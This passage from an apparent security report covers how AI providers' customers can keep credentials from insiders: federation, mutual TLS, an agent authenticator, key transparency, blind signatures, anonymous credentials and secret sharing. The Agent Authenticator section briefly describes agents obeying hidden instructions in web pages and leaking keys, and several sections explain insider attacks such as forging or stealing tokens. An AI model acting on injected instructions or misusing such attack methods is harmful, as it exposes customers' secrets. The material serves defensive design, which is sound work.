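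The exchange returns a bearer token. At Anthropic, the token lasts an hour by default, and the customer can choose any lifetime from a minute to a day. It can't last longer than twice the remaining life of the statement that the program presented, except that every token lasts at least a minute. By default it carries the same access as an API key. An engineer who can read requests inside the serving software could copy a token and use it until it expires. Anthropic's client software uses an API key instead of federation if it finds both, so a customer who switches to federation but forgets to remove an old key will keep using that key without any warning.

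OpenAI can combine the two methods. In *Configure workload identity federation with X.509 certificates*, a program presents its client certificate, receives a token that lasts at most an hour, and then sends that token with a certificate on each request. OpenAI accepts the token with any certificate that the hospital's rules allow, not just the one used to obtain it, so one hospital program could use a token stolen from another, but an outsider with no certificate could not. OpenAI also doesn't check lists of revoked certificates here, so a hospital that loses a private key has to change its rules or its root certificate.

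Anthropic has another method, in beta, for apps on Apple devices. The device generates a key inside its security chip, and Apple's App Attest service confirms that the app is a genuine copy. The device then exchanges this confirmation for a one-hour token (Anthropic's *App Attest for iOS and macOS apps*). The token identifies the app and carries no information about its user.

Google has the strongest token binding of the group, for agents that run on its cloud. It ties access tokens to each agent's 24-hour certificate and uses both mutual TLS and DPoP (Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview*), which stops a thief from using a token elsewhere. But Google's service creates the key pair when the customer deploys the agent (Google Cloud's *Context-Aware Access agent security*), so the customer has to trust Google's staff and software with the key.

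| Method | Who generates the private key | What the program sends to the model service |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual TLS (OpenAI, xAI) | Customer | Certificate and an ordinary key or token |
| Federation (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Identity provider, which may be the customer | Short-lived bearer token |
| Certificate exchange (OpenAI) | Customer | Certificate and a short-lived bearer token |
| App Attest (Anthropic, beta) | User's Apple device | One-hour token |
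| Agent Identity (Google) | Google's service | Token bound to a certificate |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic documents a way to call a model using only the holder's signature. A customer can keep every long-lived secret to itself, but the serving software still receives a readable credential that works for minutes or hours.

The method carries over only partly to other AI keys. For a weight key k, the hospital's server can generate a key pair and the developer can send Enc(pk, k), but the hospital's administrators could still read k if they control the server that holds sk. A capability key is harder because the model itself has to respond to the secret, and a language model can't be relied on to run Verify.

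### Agent Authenticator

Ganesan designed Agent Authenticator, published in November 2026, to give AI agents something like passkeys. Agents usually use whatever API keys and passwords are on a developer's machine. An agent that reads a malicious web page or bug report may follow instructions hidden in it and reveal those secrets.

The design puts the keys in a separate program, the authenticator. The agent can ask it for signatures but can't read the keys. The authenticator uses a different private key for each service and keeps them all in the machine's secure hardware. The software that launches the agent takes the service's address from the live network connection, so a deceived agent can't get a signature meant for one site and use it at another.

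Before an agent can use a key, a named person signs a mandate with their own passkey. The mandate lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, when its authority ends, and which actions need fresh approval. When an action needs fresh approval, such as publishing software, the authenticator sends a summary to the person's phone, and the approval covers only that action.

The service then checks the agent's signature, the challenge, the mandate and a counter that must rise with every use. If the counter fails to rise, this suggests someone has cloned the key, so the service revokes the key. If these checks pass, the service issues a short-lived token bound to the agent's key with DPoP. The authenticator also keeps a signed record of every action it allows or refuses. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so that later deletions can be detected.

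With no full version of the design to test, Ganesan offers only an informal argument and a comparison with five real incidents, judging that the design would have blocked three and limited the damage in two. One of the three is the Shai-Hulud worm, which stole programmers' publishing tokens and used them to spread through their software packages. On this account, the worm would have failed because the keys would not have worked on other machines and each release would have needed a person's approval. This seems plausible, although Ganesan concedes that people may approve requests without reading them.

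The design also has a weakness on the holder's machine. Secure hardware stops an intruder from copying a key, but most desktop operating systems can't prove to the hardware which program is requesting a signature, so the authenticator relies on a software check that an administrator can defeat.

The threat model covers hostile text, malicious programs on the agent's machine, network attackers and tampered cloud images, but not dishonest staff at the service that checks the signatures. The mandate would help a little against them. An operator who added a second agent key to the hospital's account would need a mandate for it, and an auditor who had the hospital's passkey from another source could see that the hospital never signed one. Adoption is a more immediate obstacle. Anthropic's federation already uses one of the token-exchange standards that Ganesan builds on, but it returns an unbound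 token.

### A second key in the holder's name

Holder-generated keys don't stop an operator of the issuing service from adding a second public key to the hospital's account. Replacing the hospital's key would lock the hospital out and probably draw a complaint within minutes, but adding a second key wouldn't affect its access. With federation, the operator could do the same by registering a second identity provider and a rule that maps it to the hospital's account. With mutual TLS, the operator could upload a second root certificate.

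The developer can require one of the hospital's existing keys to sign each new key. Every key in the account record after the first then has a signature from an earlier key, and anyone who checks the record can spot a key added without such a signature.

It can also notify the hospital of each change. An email to two or three people is easy to send and will catch a careless insider, but an insider who can edit the account may be able to change the contact address first or suppress the message. A waiting period before a new key takes effect gives the hospital time to object, provided it learns of the key.

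Key transparency is a stronger form of notice. The developer keeps all accounts' public keys in an add-only log and publishes a short fingerprint of the whole log at regular intervals. It computes the fingerprint with a tree of hashes, hashing each record and then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. To prove that a record is in the log, it supplies the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. For a million accounts, that is about 20 hashes, or less than a kilobyte. The hospital's software fetches the hospital's record every hour, checks it against the fingerprint, and raises an alarm if it finds a key that the hospital didn't create.

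A dishonest developer could show the hospital one version of the log and its own servers another. To prevent this, independent witnesses sign each fingerprint after checking that the new log extends the old one, and everyone compares the same signed fingerprints. The log may also need to hide customers' names, since a list of organisations approved for dangerous biology would interest people with harmful aims. CONIKS, a 2015 design for messaging services, replaces each name with a value that outsiders can't link to it.

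Website certificates give the best evidence that such logs catch insiders. In September 2015, Google found an unrequested certificate for google.com in a public certificate log. Employees at Symantec had issued it during internal testing, which they could do without knowing Google's private key, and the company dismissed them.

Website logs work well partly because the browser, which belongs to neither the certificate authority nor the site, can refuse a certificate that isn't in a log. In messaging apps such as WhatsApp, which introduced key transparency in 2023, users' phones do the checking. But an AI company controls the serving software, which accepts or rejects keys. An engineer who can change that software can make it accept an unlogged key, and the hospital will see nothing wrong in the log. Key transparency therefore exposes an operator who misuses the issuing service, but the serving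 software needs separate protection. Key transparency also detects misuse only after it happens, so with hourly checks a bad key could be in use for an hour before anyone notices.

### Lost keys

If the hospital loses its only private key, the developer has no copy to give back. Any recovery process the developer runs gives the developer's staff another way to add a key.

On an ordinary OpenAI account, a user who can't use a passkey can choose another sign-in method (OpenAI), so the account is only as safe as the weakest method available. The stricter setting, Advanced Account Security, removes most of these alternatives. OpenAI made it compulsory from June 2026 for individual members of its restricted cybersecurity programme who use the most capable and permissive models (*Introducing Advanced Account Security*, 2026). Organisations can instead confirm that their own login system resists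 phishing.

A user who enrols must set up at least two passkeys or hardware keys and save a set of single-use recovery keys. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, a valid recovery key unlocks the account only after 48 hours, and support staff can't switch off the setting to let the user in sooner. But OpenAI provides the recovery keys during setup, so unless the user's browser generates them, the issuer's software holds them at first, much as it does an ordinary API key. The setting also isn't available for enterprise-managed accounts, which a hospital would most likely have.

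The hospital can avoid most of this by registering several hardware keys at the start and keeping them in different buildings. If it loses one, it can use another to sign the replacement, so the developer's staff have a decision to make only if the hospital loses them all.

Even then, the developer can avoid adding a key to the old account by closing it, verifying the hospital again from the beginning, and opening a new account under a new identifier, with a public notice and a delay. Nobody could then use recovery to send requests in the old account's name. The hospital would lose a few days of access and some administrators' time, but no data, because the key only authorises requests to a model. This approach would be intolerable for a key that decrypts data, because the data would be lost with the key.

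## Credentials issued blind

When the hospital generates its own key pair, the developer never learns the private key, but the public key still identifies the hospital at every request. A blind signature avoids this. The hospital gets the developer's signature on a number that the developer can't see. Later it shows the number and the signature, which proves that it is an approved customer without revealing which one. The cryptographer David Chaum introduced the idea in the early 1980s for untraceable electronic payments. A common analogy is an envelope lined with carbon paper. The signer writes on the outside, the pressure marks the slip inside, and the owner later takes the slip out.

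### Blind RSA with small numbers

The RSA public-key scheme makes blind signing easy. The signer multiplies two secret primes to get n, publishes n and an exponent e, and keeps a matching exponent d secret. Raising a number to the power d and then to the power e, modulo n, gives back the original number. The signature on a number m is therefore s = m^d mod n, and anyone can check it by testing whether s^e mod n = m. Finding d without the primes is as hard as factoring n, which nobody can do on an ordinary computer when n is 2,048 bits long.

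As a toy example, let n = 61 · 53 = 3233, e = 17 and d = 2753. The hospital wants a signature on 65, which it picked at random as an access token.

1. The hospital picks a random blinding factor, r = 7. It computes 7¹⁷ mod 3233 = 2369, multiplies this by 65, and sends the developer the result modulo 3233, which is 2034.
2. The developer checks that the hospital is an approved customer, computes 2034²⁷⁵³ mod 3233 = 883, and returns 883.
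3. The hospital divides by 7. Modulo 3233 this means multiplying by 462, because 7 · 462 = 3234, which leaves 1. The result is 588.
4. The signature on 65 is 588, and anyone can confirm that 588¹⁷ mod 3233 = 65.

This works because signing turns the factor r^e into plain r, which the hospital can remove:

(m · r^e)^d = m^d · r (mod n)

The developer has seen only 2034 and 883. It would have seen the same two numbers if the message had been 1752 and the blinding factor 2058. Almost every other message also has a blinding factor that fits, so no amount of computing power can identify the right message. When someone later presents 65 and 588, the developer can't tell which of its signing sessions produced them.

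The token is a bearer credential, and the serving software sees it when the hospital spends it. The software then adds the token, 65, to a list of spent tokens and refuses it from then on, so a copy in a log is useless. An engineer who controls the serving software could still take a token as it arrives, send the hospital a false error message, and spend the token on their own question. Each theft would give the engineer one request, whereas a copied API key would give them thousands.

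### Why real schemes hash the message first

Signatures in the toy scheme are easy to forge. Anyone can choose 2 as a signature and compute 2¹⁷ mod 3233 = 1752, which gives a valid signature on 1752 without the private key. Multiplying two valid signatures also gives a valid signature on the product of their messages, so a customer could turn a few purchased tokens into many. For example, 588 is valid for 65 and 2 is valid for 1752, so 1176 is valid for 65 · 1752, which is 725 modulo 3233.

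Real schemes therefore hash the message and pad the hash to the length of n before blinding it. The server accepts s only if s^e equals the padded hash. A forger who starts from a chosen signature has to find a message with a particular hash, which is impractical. Multiplying two signatures doesn't help either, because the product of two padded hashes is almost never the padded hash of any message the forger can find.

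*RSA Blind Signatures* (Denis, Jacobs and Wood, 2023) specifies such a scheme with a standard padding method called PSS, so that ordinary RSA software can check the result. It cites a proof that, under an assumption about RSA somewhat stronger than the usual one, a customer who obtains some number of signatures can't produce even one more. Someone with a quantum computer could factor n and forge tokens, but couldn't reveal which customer got an old one, because the developer's records fit almost every message equally well.

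Customers also need some protection from the issuer. Denis and colleagues warn that a dishonest issuer could publish a malformed public key and use it to learn messages that are easy to guess. Adding 32 random bytes to the message prevents this. More simply, the issuer could give each customer a different public key and identify a token's owner by which key verifies it. Customers can detect this by comparing the keys they receive.

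Signing blind is also risky for the developer. If the developer used the same key to sign software updates, a customer could submit a blinded update and get it signed. The developer also can't check whether a blinded message is for the general tier or the biology tier. To fix this, it can use a separate signing key for each tier and each month, or a partially blind signature. With a partially blind signature, both sides can read one part of the message, such as the tier and expiry date, and only the customer can read the rest.

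### Oblivious pseudorandom functions

A pseudorandom function F(k, x) uses a secret key k to turn an input x into an output that looks random to anyone without k. In the oblivious version, or OPRF, the server supplies k and the client supplies x. The client learns F(k, x) and nothing about k, while the server learns neither x nor the output.

Davidson, Faz-Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Oblivious Pseudorandom Functions (OPRFs) Using Prime-Order Groups*, give the standard construction. It uses the same kind of group as Schnorr signatures, with q elements. The client hashes x to a group element P, picks a random r, and sends

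B = P^r

The server applies its key and returns

E = B^k

The client removes r, using its inverse modulo q, and hashes the result:

N = E^(1/r) = P^k

F(k, x) = H(x, N)

In the toy group of powers of 2 modulo 23, with q = 11, let P = 13, r = 3 and k = 5. The client sends 13³ = 12 and the server returns 12⁵ = 18. The inverse of 3 modulo 11 is 4, so the client computes 18⁴ = 4. This equals 13⁵, which the server could have computed directly if it had known P.

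An OPRF can replace the blind signature in an access token. The hospital picks a random x, obtains F(k, x) from the developer, and later presents both. The server recomputes F(k, x) and checks that it matches. These tokens are smaller than RSA tokens, but the machine that checks them needs k, and anyone with k can make tokens. An engineer who can read the checking software's memory can therefore find k and make tokens, whereas with blind RSA the engineer would find only a public key there.

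Davidson and colleagues also describe two extensions. In the verifiable version, the server publishes g^k and proves each time that it used the same k, so it cannot mark customers by using a different key for each. The partially oblivious version adds a public input that both sides know, such as an expiry date.

Privacy Pass, a set of standards from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), uses both blind RSA and verifiable OPRFs. It lets a website confirm that a visitor has passed a check, such as proving they are human, without learning who they are.

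### Password login with OPAQUE

People often log in to a developer's web console with passwords, and in an ordinary login the server receives the password before hashing it. *The OPAQUE Augmented Password-Authenticated Key Exchange (aPAKE) Protocol* (Bourdrez, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2025) specifies OPAQUE, which uses an oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF) so that the server never receives the password, even at registration.

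To register, the hospital's administrator types a password pw, and the browser or app sends it in blinded form. The server derives an OPRF key k for that account from a master seed, applies it, and returns the result. The client now has F(k, pw). It puts this through a deliberately slow hash, called stretching, and combines the two:

w = KDF(F(k, pw), Stretch(F(k, pw)))

KDF is a key derivation function, which turns secret data into cryptographic keys. The client derives a private key and its public key from w and a random number. It sends the server a record containing the public key, the random number, a tag for checking that the password was right, and a key for masking the record in transit. It then deletes the private key.

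At login, the client sends the blinded password again. The server replies with the OPRF result and a masked copy of the random number and tag. If the password is right, the client gets the same w, unmasks the reply and rebuilds its private key, which it uses to prove its identity and agree on a session key with the server. A wrong password produces a different w, so the tag doesn't match.

A database reader who copies the record but lacks k can't test password guesses, which is better than ordinary password hashing. But an insider with both the record and k can guess a password pw′, compute F(k, pw′), stretch it, derive the public key, and compare it with the one on file. The insider can do this without contacting the hospital, and limits on login attempts don't apply. If each guess takes half a second on one processor core, 1,000 cores can try the billion most common passwords in about six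 days.

The insider may not need the record, because anyone who starts a login receives the masked reply, and someone who knows k can test guesses against it. Bourdrez and colleagues warn that a leaked master seed compromises every account that relies on it. They say that offline guessing by a corrupt server is inevitable in any single-server protocol of this kind, and that splitting k among several servers avoids it. An engineer who can edit the login page can more easily copy the password as the administrator types it.

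Attackers can't guess a random 256-bit secret, so OPAQUE adds little for the hospital's programs, which can store a key pair. It is useful for people who insist on passwords.

### Credentials with hidden attributes

A single-use token requires one signing session per request, whereas an anonymous credential can be issued once and used many times. The credential can contain several values, called attributes, some of which the issuer never sees. It relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which let the holder prove to a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

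Yun and Wood (2025), in *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*, describe a design called ARC. The hospital's software picks a secret m₁ and hides it in a commitment,

C = g^m₁ · h^r

where g and h are fixed group elements and r is random. Every possible m₁ has some r that gives the same C, so the developer learns nothing from it. The developer's private key consists mainly of three numbers, x₀, x₁ and x₂. It combines them with C and a similar commitment to a value m₂, which describes the context of the request, and after unblinding the hospital holds two group elements that satisfy

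U′ = U^(x₀ + x₁·m₁ + x₂·m₂)

Only someone with the private key can produce such a pair. To use the credential, the hospital raises U and U′ to the same fresh random power. The new pair satisfies the same equation but looks unrelated to the old one. The hospital hides the new U′ in another commitment and proves in zero knowledge that it knows an m₁ that satisfies the equation.

To enforce a limit of, say, 1,000 requests a day, the server also requires each request to include a tag computed from m₁, the date and a counter below 1,000. Honest use never repeats a tag. The 1,001st request that day has to reuse a counter value, so its tag matches one the server has already received.

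The IETF's Privacy Pass group stopped work on this design on 22 July because it could not find an attractive version that stays unlinkable against quantum computers, according to the history page of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026). The concern is reasonable because someone could record today's requests and link them years later, when it would be too late to change the scheme.

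*Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) proposes a credential that holds a balance. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026) adapts it to Privacy Pass and mentions access to AI models as a use. Suppose the hospital's credential holds 100 credits and a request may use up to 10. The hospital reveals the credential's nullifier, a one-time serial number that the developer has never seen, and proves that the hidden balance is at least 10. The old credential can't be used again. If the answer uses only 6 credits, the developer returns a refund of 4, which the hospital uses to build a new credential holding 94. The developer doesn't learn the balance and can't link the new credential to the old one.

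Because each request has to wait for the previous refund, a thief and the hospital can't both use a copied credential. Whoever spends it first gets the refund, and the other's copy stops working. This makes theft obvious to the hospital, but the wait for refunds also means that programs running in parallel need several credentials. Checking these credentials requires the issuer's private key, as it does for ARC, so Schlesinger and Meunier require the same organisation to issue and check them. Both credit-token drafts were individual proposals dated February 2026 and set to expire in August.

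### Hiding the secret and hiding who used it

Most of this research aims to stop a service from profiling its users, and protection against staff who steal credentials is a by-product. If the hospital wants only to keep its secret from the developer, an ordinary key pair is simpler and better. A partially blind signature with the hospital's name in the public part could also do this, but the serving software would still receive a usable token each time.

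Hiding who used the credential gives some protection against insiders, because a support engineer who reads the logs can't look up everything the hospital asked last month. A biotech company might care about this even more than a hospital, since its questions could reveal what it plans to develop.

But anonymity removes the evidence that signed requests provide, which could clear the hospital or the developer's staff of misuse. The developer also can't cancel one customer's unspent tokens, because it doesn't know which ones they are. It has to either wait for them to expire or change the signing key for everyone.

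Anonymous tokens seem poorly suited to a restricted biology tier. The developer approved the hospital because of who it is, and it monitors use for signs of misuse. With anonymous tokens, it would know only that a request came from some approved customer. If the tier has 40 customers and one of them works on a rare virus, that customer's questions will probably identify it anyway. Anonymous access fits general-purpose models better because they have millions of users and most requests are harmless.

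Blind issuance also does little for the other kinds of AI key. A developer that encrypts its own weights has to handle the weight key when it encrypts them. A capability key has to work inside the model, whereas blind tokens are checked by software outside it.

### Blind tickets for language models

*A Practical and Privacy-Preserving Framework for Real-World Large Language Model Services* (Mao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) applies partially blind signatures to AI services. In its pay-per-request mode, a customer logs in, pays for N requests, generates N random tickets, and has the provider sign them blind. The public part of each ticket states the model and the maximum length of the request in text tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The customer then logs out and sends one ticket with each question. The provider keeps a list of used tickets. All customers buy requests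 of the same fixed size, because an unusual number of text tokens could identify a customer.

In the paper's subscription mode, the customer has one ticket at a time. Each request includes the current ticket and a new blinded one, which the provider signs and returns with the answer. All monthly subscriptions end on the same day, so the expiry date doesn't identify anyone. The paper treats recording used tickets as optional unless the provider wants to stop people from sharing accounts, but the record is also essential against insiders. Without it, an insider who finds a ticket in a log can use it until the end of the month, and gets a new one with every answer.

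The team tested both modes with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, asking the same question ten times in each. An answer took 45.0 seconds without tickets, 47.6 seconds (5.7% longer) in the pay-per-request mode and 49.8 seconds (10.5% longer) in the subscription mode. These percentages are small mainly because the model was so slow. If the pay-per-request mode always added 2.6 seconds, it would more than double the wait for a two-second answer. Some of the added time may be variation between runs, and a better implementation would surely be faster, since RSA operations take milliseconds.

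In *LLM-Tor*, prince776 describes their own working service of this kind, a proxy between users and ordinary AI providers. Users buy credits under their own names, exchange them for blind RSA tokens, and spend the tokens through Tor, a network that hides their internet addresses. The proxy can't connect a payment to a question, but the AI provider still receives the question and may keep it.

### ZK API usage credits

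*ZK API Usage Credits* (Crapis and Buterin, 2026) proposes a system in which users pay in advance on a blockchain and then call a model anonymously. In the paper's example, a user deposits 100 USDC, a digital currency worth about a dollar a unit, and makes 500 queries. The provider knows that someone has paid for each query, but can't link the queries to the depositor or to each other.

The user generates a secret k and deposits an amount D in a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that holds money under fixed rules. The contract adds ID = H(k) to a public tree of hashes, like the one used for key transparency. Each query then uses a numbered ticket, i = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and includes a zero-knowledge proof of two things. One is that the user knows the secret behind some ID in the tree, without saying which. The other is that the user can afford the query:

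(i + 1) · C_max ≤ D + R

C_max is the most a query can cost. If C_max is 20 cents, a $100 deposit covers 500 tickets. After each query, the provider signs a refund for the unused part of C_max, and R is the total of the user's refunds so far. If each query costs 5 cents, the refunds raise the number of tickets to nearly 2,000.

A device called a rate-limit nullifier stops users from spending a ticket twice. For ticket i and message M, the user computes

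a = H(k, i)

x = H(M)

y = k + a·x

and sends x, y and the nullifier H(a). The proof shows that these values are correct. The provider can't work out k from a single pair (x, y), because it doesn't know a. If the user spends the same ticket on a different message, the nullifier repeats, and the provider has two points on the same line. Suppose k = 7 and a = 3. A message with x = 2 gives y = 13, and another with x = 5 gives y = 22. The slope is (22 − 13) / (5 − 2) = 3, so k = 13 − 3·2 = 7. Anyone who knows k can claim the deposit. (Reusing r exposes a Schnorr private key in the same way, but here the designers want it to happen.)

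This scheme protects the credential well against a dishonest engineer. The secret k never leaves the user's machine, and each proof covers a hash of the question, so nobody can copy a proof from a log and use it with a different question.

In the discussion below the proposal, a reader pointed out another way users can cheat the payment system. A user could run up a bill, deliberately reveal their own k, and claim the deposit back before the provider collected its money. Delaying such claims would probably fix this. Another reader built a demonstration that includes most of the proposal but leaves out the rate limits and penalties, which would have made the demonstration more complex and its proofs slower to generate.

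### How timing and length can re-link requests

A former machine-learning engineer at Hugging Face, an AI company, raised a more serious objection in the same discussion. Even if the cryptography hides who sent a request, the provider still knows how long each answer is, how soon the first word appeared, and how quickly the rest followed. These depend on what the user asks and how they phrase it, so software could sort anonymous requests into groups that probably come from the same person.

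The engineer cited an attack on Tor that matched traffic with about 96% accuracy, and a 2025 flaw, since patched, in vLLM, a popular program for running language models. vLLM replied faster to a request that began with the same text as another, and the timing separated matching from non-matching requests almost perfectly. Neither result shows how well a provider could group ordinary AI requests. The Tor attack matched two ends of the same connection, which is easier than recognising one person across separate conversations.

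Still, the objection looks right in principle. Many chat programs resend the whole conversation with each new question, so those requests can be linked without statistical analysis. Another participant argued that anyone who uses such a service for long enough will reveal who they are through their prompts. Supporters replied that anonymous payment and private content are separate problems. They compared the situation to encrypted web connections, which they said are worth having even though websites can recognise browsers by other means.

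The engineer suggested selling answers in a few fixed sizes, such as 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 text tokens, at a flat price and without refunds. All requests of the same size would then look the same on the bill. Users would pay an estimated 20% to 40% more, because they would often buy more length than they used. Having no refunds would stop the provider from cheating by refunding too little, which an anonymous user can't complain about without giving up anonymity. Padding answers to a standard length would also hide some of the timing.

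Crapis instead published a version that keeps refunds as an encrypted running total, which the provider can add to without reading. The engineer found a flaw in this too. The provider signed each encrypted total and received the same one back with the next request. Although the design was otherwise sound, this one repeated value was enough to let the provider follow a user from query to query, and a short simulation recovered every user's full history. Crapis easily fixed the error by adding a step that re-randomises the total each time.

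### Abuse by anonymous users

A provider that can't identify its users can't ban them in the usual way. With credit tokens, it can refuse the refund after a harmful request, which destroys the rest of that credential's balance. The user then has to ask for a new credential, normally under their own name, and a customer who repeatedly asks for new ones early will attract attention. Schlesinger and Meunier acknowledge that an honest user whose refund is refused has no technical remedy.

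LLM-Tor gives each user two long-lived blind tokens, one permanent and one renewed monthly, and requires both with every request. Together they act as a pseudonym that the proxy can block without knowing who the user is. But they also make all of a user's requests linkable to each other, so if one request reveals the user's name, the others can be traced to that user too.

Crapis and Buterin add a second deposit, S, that the provider can destroy if a user breaks its rules, for example by asking for help to build a weapon. The provider can't keep the money, so it gains nothing from false accusations. Each penalty appears on the blockchain with the nullifier of the offending request, so outsiders can see how often the provider imposes them. The original post leaves open how the contract would find the right deposit, since nobody can link a nullifier to a deposit. Users might have to prove that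 none of their nullifiers is on the list of penalties before they can withdraw.

A fine might discourage spam, but someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably pay it. The provider may also have answered the request before detecting it. The provider could regain some control by admitting only vetted organisations to the tree of depositors, but if one of them misused the model, the provider would not know which one.

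### Signing tokens for oneself

Blind issuance protects the customer's token from the issuer, and the proofs of security protect the issuer from customers who forge tokens. Neither protects against an insider who holds the signing key. With d = 2753, an employee can pick any number, sign it at home, and spend it as a valid token. Keeping d in secure hardware stops the employee from copying it, but an operator of the issuing service can still submit their own blinded numbers, and the hardware will sign them because it cannot distinguish them from customers' numbers.

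The blockchain system is somewhat better in this respect, because nobody can join the tree of depositors without a public deposit. But an insider with the key that signs refunds could make one small deposit and then grant themselves unlimited refunds.

Blindness also makes this kind of fraud harder to detect. An auditor can check each ordinary certificate that someone used against the list of those the developer issued, but for blind tokens the auditor can compare only the totals. If the developer signed a million tokens in a month and customers redeemed 900,000, an insider could redeem 100,000 forged ones before the total redeemed exceeded the total signed.

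## Splitting the issuer's master key

An insider who has the issuer's master key can make a valid credential in any customer's name, however carefully the customers guard their own secrets. Some issuers use the master key to sign credentials, as in the token, certificate and blind-signature schemes described so far. Others compute each customer's secret from it, so anyone who has the key can recompute every secret. In both cases, the usual remedy is to divide the key among several people or machines so that none can use it alone.

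### Key escrow

In identity-based encryption, the issuer can recompute everyone's private keys. Adi Shamir proposed it in 1984 so that a sender could encrypt a message knowing only the recipient's name or email address, without looking up a public key. The issuer picks a master key s and publishes g^s. To enrol the hospital, it hashes the hospital's name to a group element Q and gives the hospital the private key D = Q^s.

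The first practical scheme relies on a pairing, a function e of two group elements that satisfies

e(Q^a, g^b) = e(Q, g)^(a·b)

A sender picks a random number r, sends g^r, and masks the message with e(Q, g^s)^r. The hospital computes e(D, g^r). Both values equal e(Q, g)^(r·s), so the hospital can remove the mask.

The issuer can also remove it, because the issuer can compute D from the hospital's name at any time. Cryptographers call this key escrow. In *Certificateless Public Key Cryptography*, Al-Riyami and Paterson (2003) point out that in the signature version the issuer can also forge anyone's signature, so a signature doesn't prove who made it. They thought this might confine identity-based systems to small closed groups and uses with modest security needs.

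In this alternative, the issuer supplies only a partial private key, D. The hospital picks its own secret x, uses D^x as its full private key, and publishes g^x and g^(s·x) as its public key. Senders now mask messages with e(Q, g^(s·x))^r. The issuer knows s but not x, and nobody knows a practical way for it to compute the mask without x.

The scheme is called certificateless because the hospital's public key has no certificate. A stranger who swaps in a false public key can't read what senders encrypt with it, because decryption also requires D. The issuer has D, so it can pick its own x′, publish the matching public key as the hospital's, and read those messages. Al-Riyami and Paterson have to assume that the issuer never does this. They note that people already trust certificate authorities in roughly the same way, although an authority that issues a false certificate leaves evidence.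 To get similar evidence, they have the hospital fix its public key first and hash that key into Q along with its name. If two working public keys then turn up for one hospital, the issuer must have made both partial keys.

Certificateless cryptography keeps the holder's secret from the issuer, but at best it detects a duplicate key rather than preventing one. Al-Riyami and Paterson mention dividing the master key among several issuers as a partial solution to escrow, though this requires extra communication and infrastructure.

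### The Microsoft signing key

The best-documented theft of a master key happened at Microsoft. In May and June 2023 a group with ties to the Chinese government, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The group had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016, and it used the key to sign its own access tokens, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). (The board was a US government panel that investigated major security incidents.)

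The key should have worked only for consumer accounts. A flaw in how Microsoft's software checked tokens made it work for business and government accounts too, which gave the group access to essentially any mailbox on Microsoft's hosted email service. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced such keys by hand and stopped doing so that year after the process caused a major outage. It had no automatic alert for keys left in use too long.

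Microsoft never found out how the group got the key. It examined 46 hypotheses, including that an insider had copied the key during its creation. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory that a computer saves when the program fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of a dump containing the key, but it didn't correct the announcement until March 2024. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the company lacked the logs to establish how or when the theft took place, so Microsoft could neither confirm the insider hypothesis nor rule it out.

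Some of the board's advice would limit the damage from any stolen master key. The board recommends replacing keys automatically and often, for example monthly, and using separate keys for separate customers. It also wants providers to log all access to private keys and keep the logs for at least two years after a key expires.

The board also recommends stateful tokens, which Google adopted widely after an earlier attack. The issuing service records each token in a database, and servers reject any token that isn't there. An insider who has copied the signing key then also needs permission to write to the database to forge a valid token. But servers have to look up tokens in a database, which signed tokens were meant to avoid.

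### Dividing a secret into shares

Giving each of three people a third of a 256-bit key is a poor way to split it. Two of them could combine their pieces and guess the missing 85 bits in several hours at 10²¹ guesses a second. All three would also have to be present whenever the issuer needed the key.

In 1979 Shamir published a much better method. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while one point leaves the line's slope open. Suppose the secret is 11 and all arithmetic is modulo 17. A dealer picks a random slope, 5, and computes points on the line

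f(x) = 11 + 5x (mod 17)

Custodian 1 gets f(1) = 16. Custodian 2 gets f(2) = 21, which is 4 modulo 17, and custodian 3 gets f(3) = 26, which is 9. Any two of them can recover the secret. Custodians 1 and 3 compute the slope as (9 − 16) / (3 − 1) = −7/2. Modulo 17, −7 is the same as 10, so the slope is 10/2 = 5 and the secret is 16 − 5 = 11.

One custodian's share contains no information about the secret. If the secret were 2, a slope of 14 would also give custodian 1 a share of 16. Every other possible secret has a slope that fits too, so more computing power doesn't help.

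The custodians can also recover the secret by multiplying each share by a weight and adding the results. For custodians 1 and 3 the weights are

λ₁ = 3 / (3 − 1) = 10 (mod 17)

λ₃ = 1 / (1 − 3) = 8 (mod 17)

and 10·16 + 8·9 = 232, which is 11 modulo 17. The weights depend only on who takes part, so they needn't be secret. To require t custodians instead of two, the dealer uses a polynomial with t coefficients, since t points determine it and t − 1 points don't.

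The dealer is a weak point because it had the number 11 before anyone else had a share. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) lists what custodians have to trust a dealer to do: generate good random numbers, keep the secrets confidential, and delete them afterwards. Custodians can check that their shares are consistent with each other, but they can't check that the dealer deleted the key. If the dealer is a program on the developer's server, an engineer who can change that program has the same opportunity to copy the key as with an ordinary API key.

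### Creating a key that nobody has held

Distributed key generation removes the need for a single dealer. Each custodian acts as dealer for a secret of their own, and the master key is the sum of these secrets, which nobody computes. Suppose the three custodians pick the lines 3 + 2x, 6 + x and 2 + 2x. Each evaluates their line at 1, 2 and 3, keeps one value and privately sends one to each of the other two custodians.

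| | For custodian 1 | For custodian 2 | For custodian 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custodian 1's line, 3 + 2x | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Custodian 2's line, 6 + x | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Custodian 3's line, 2 + 2x | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Total modulo 17 | 16 | 4 | 9 |

The three lines add up to 11 + 5x, so the totals are the same shares as before. But this time no person or machine has held the number 11. Custodian 1 knows its own secret, 3, and has received 7 and 4, which don't reveal the other two secrets.

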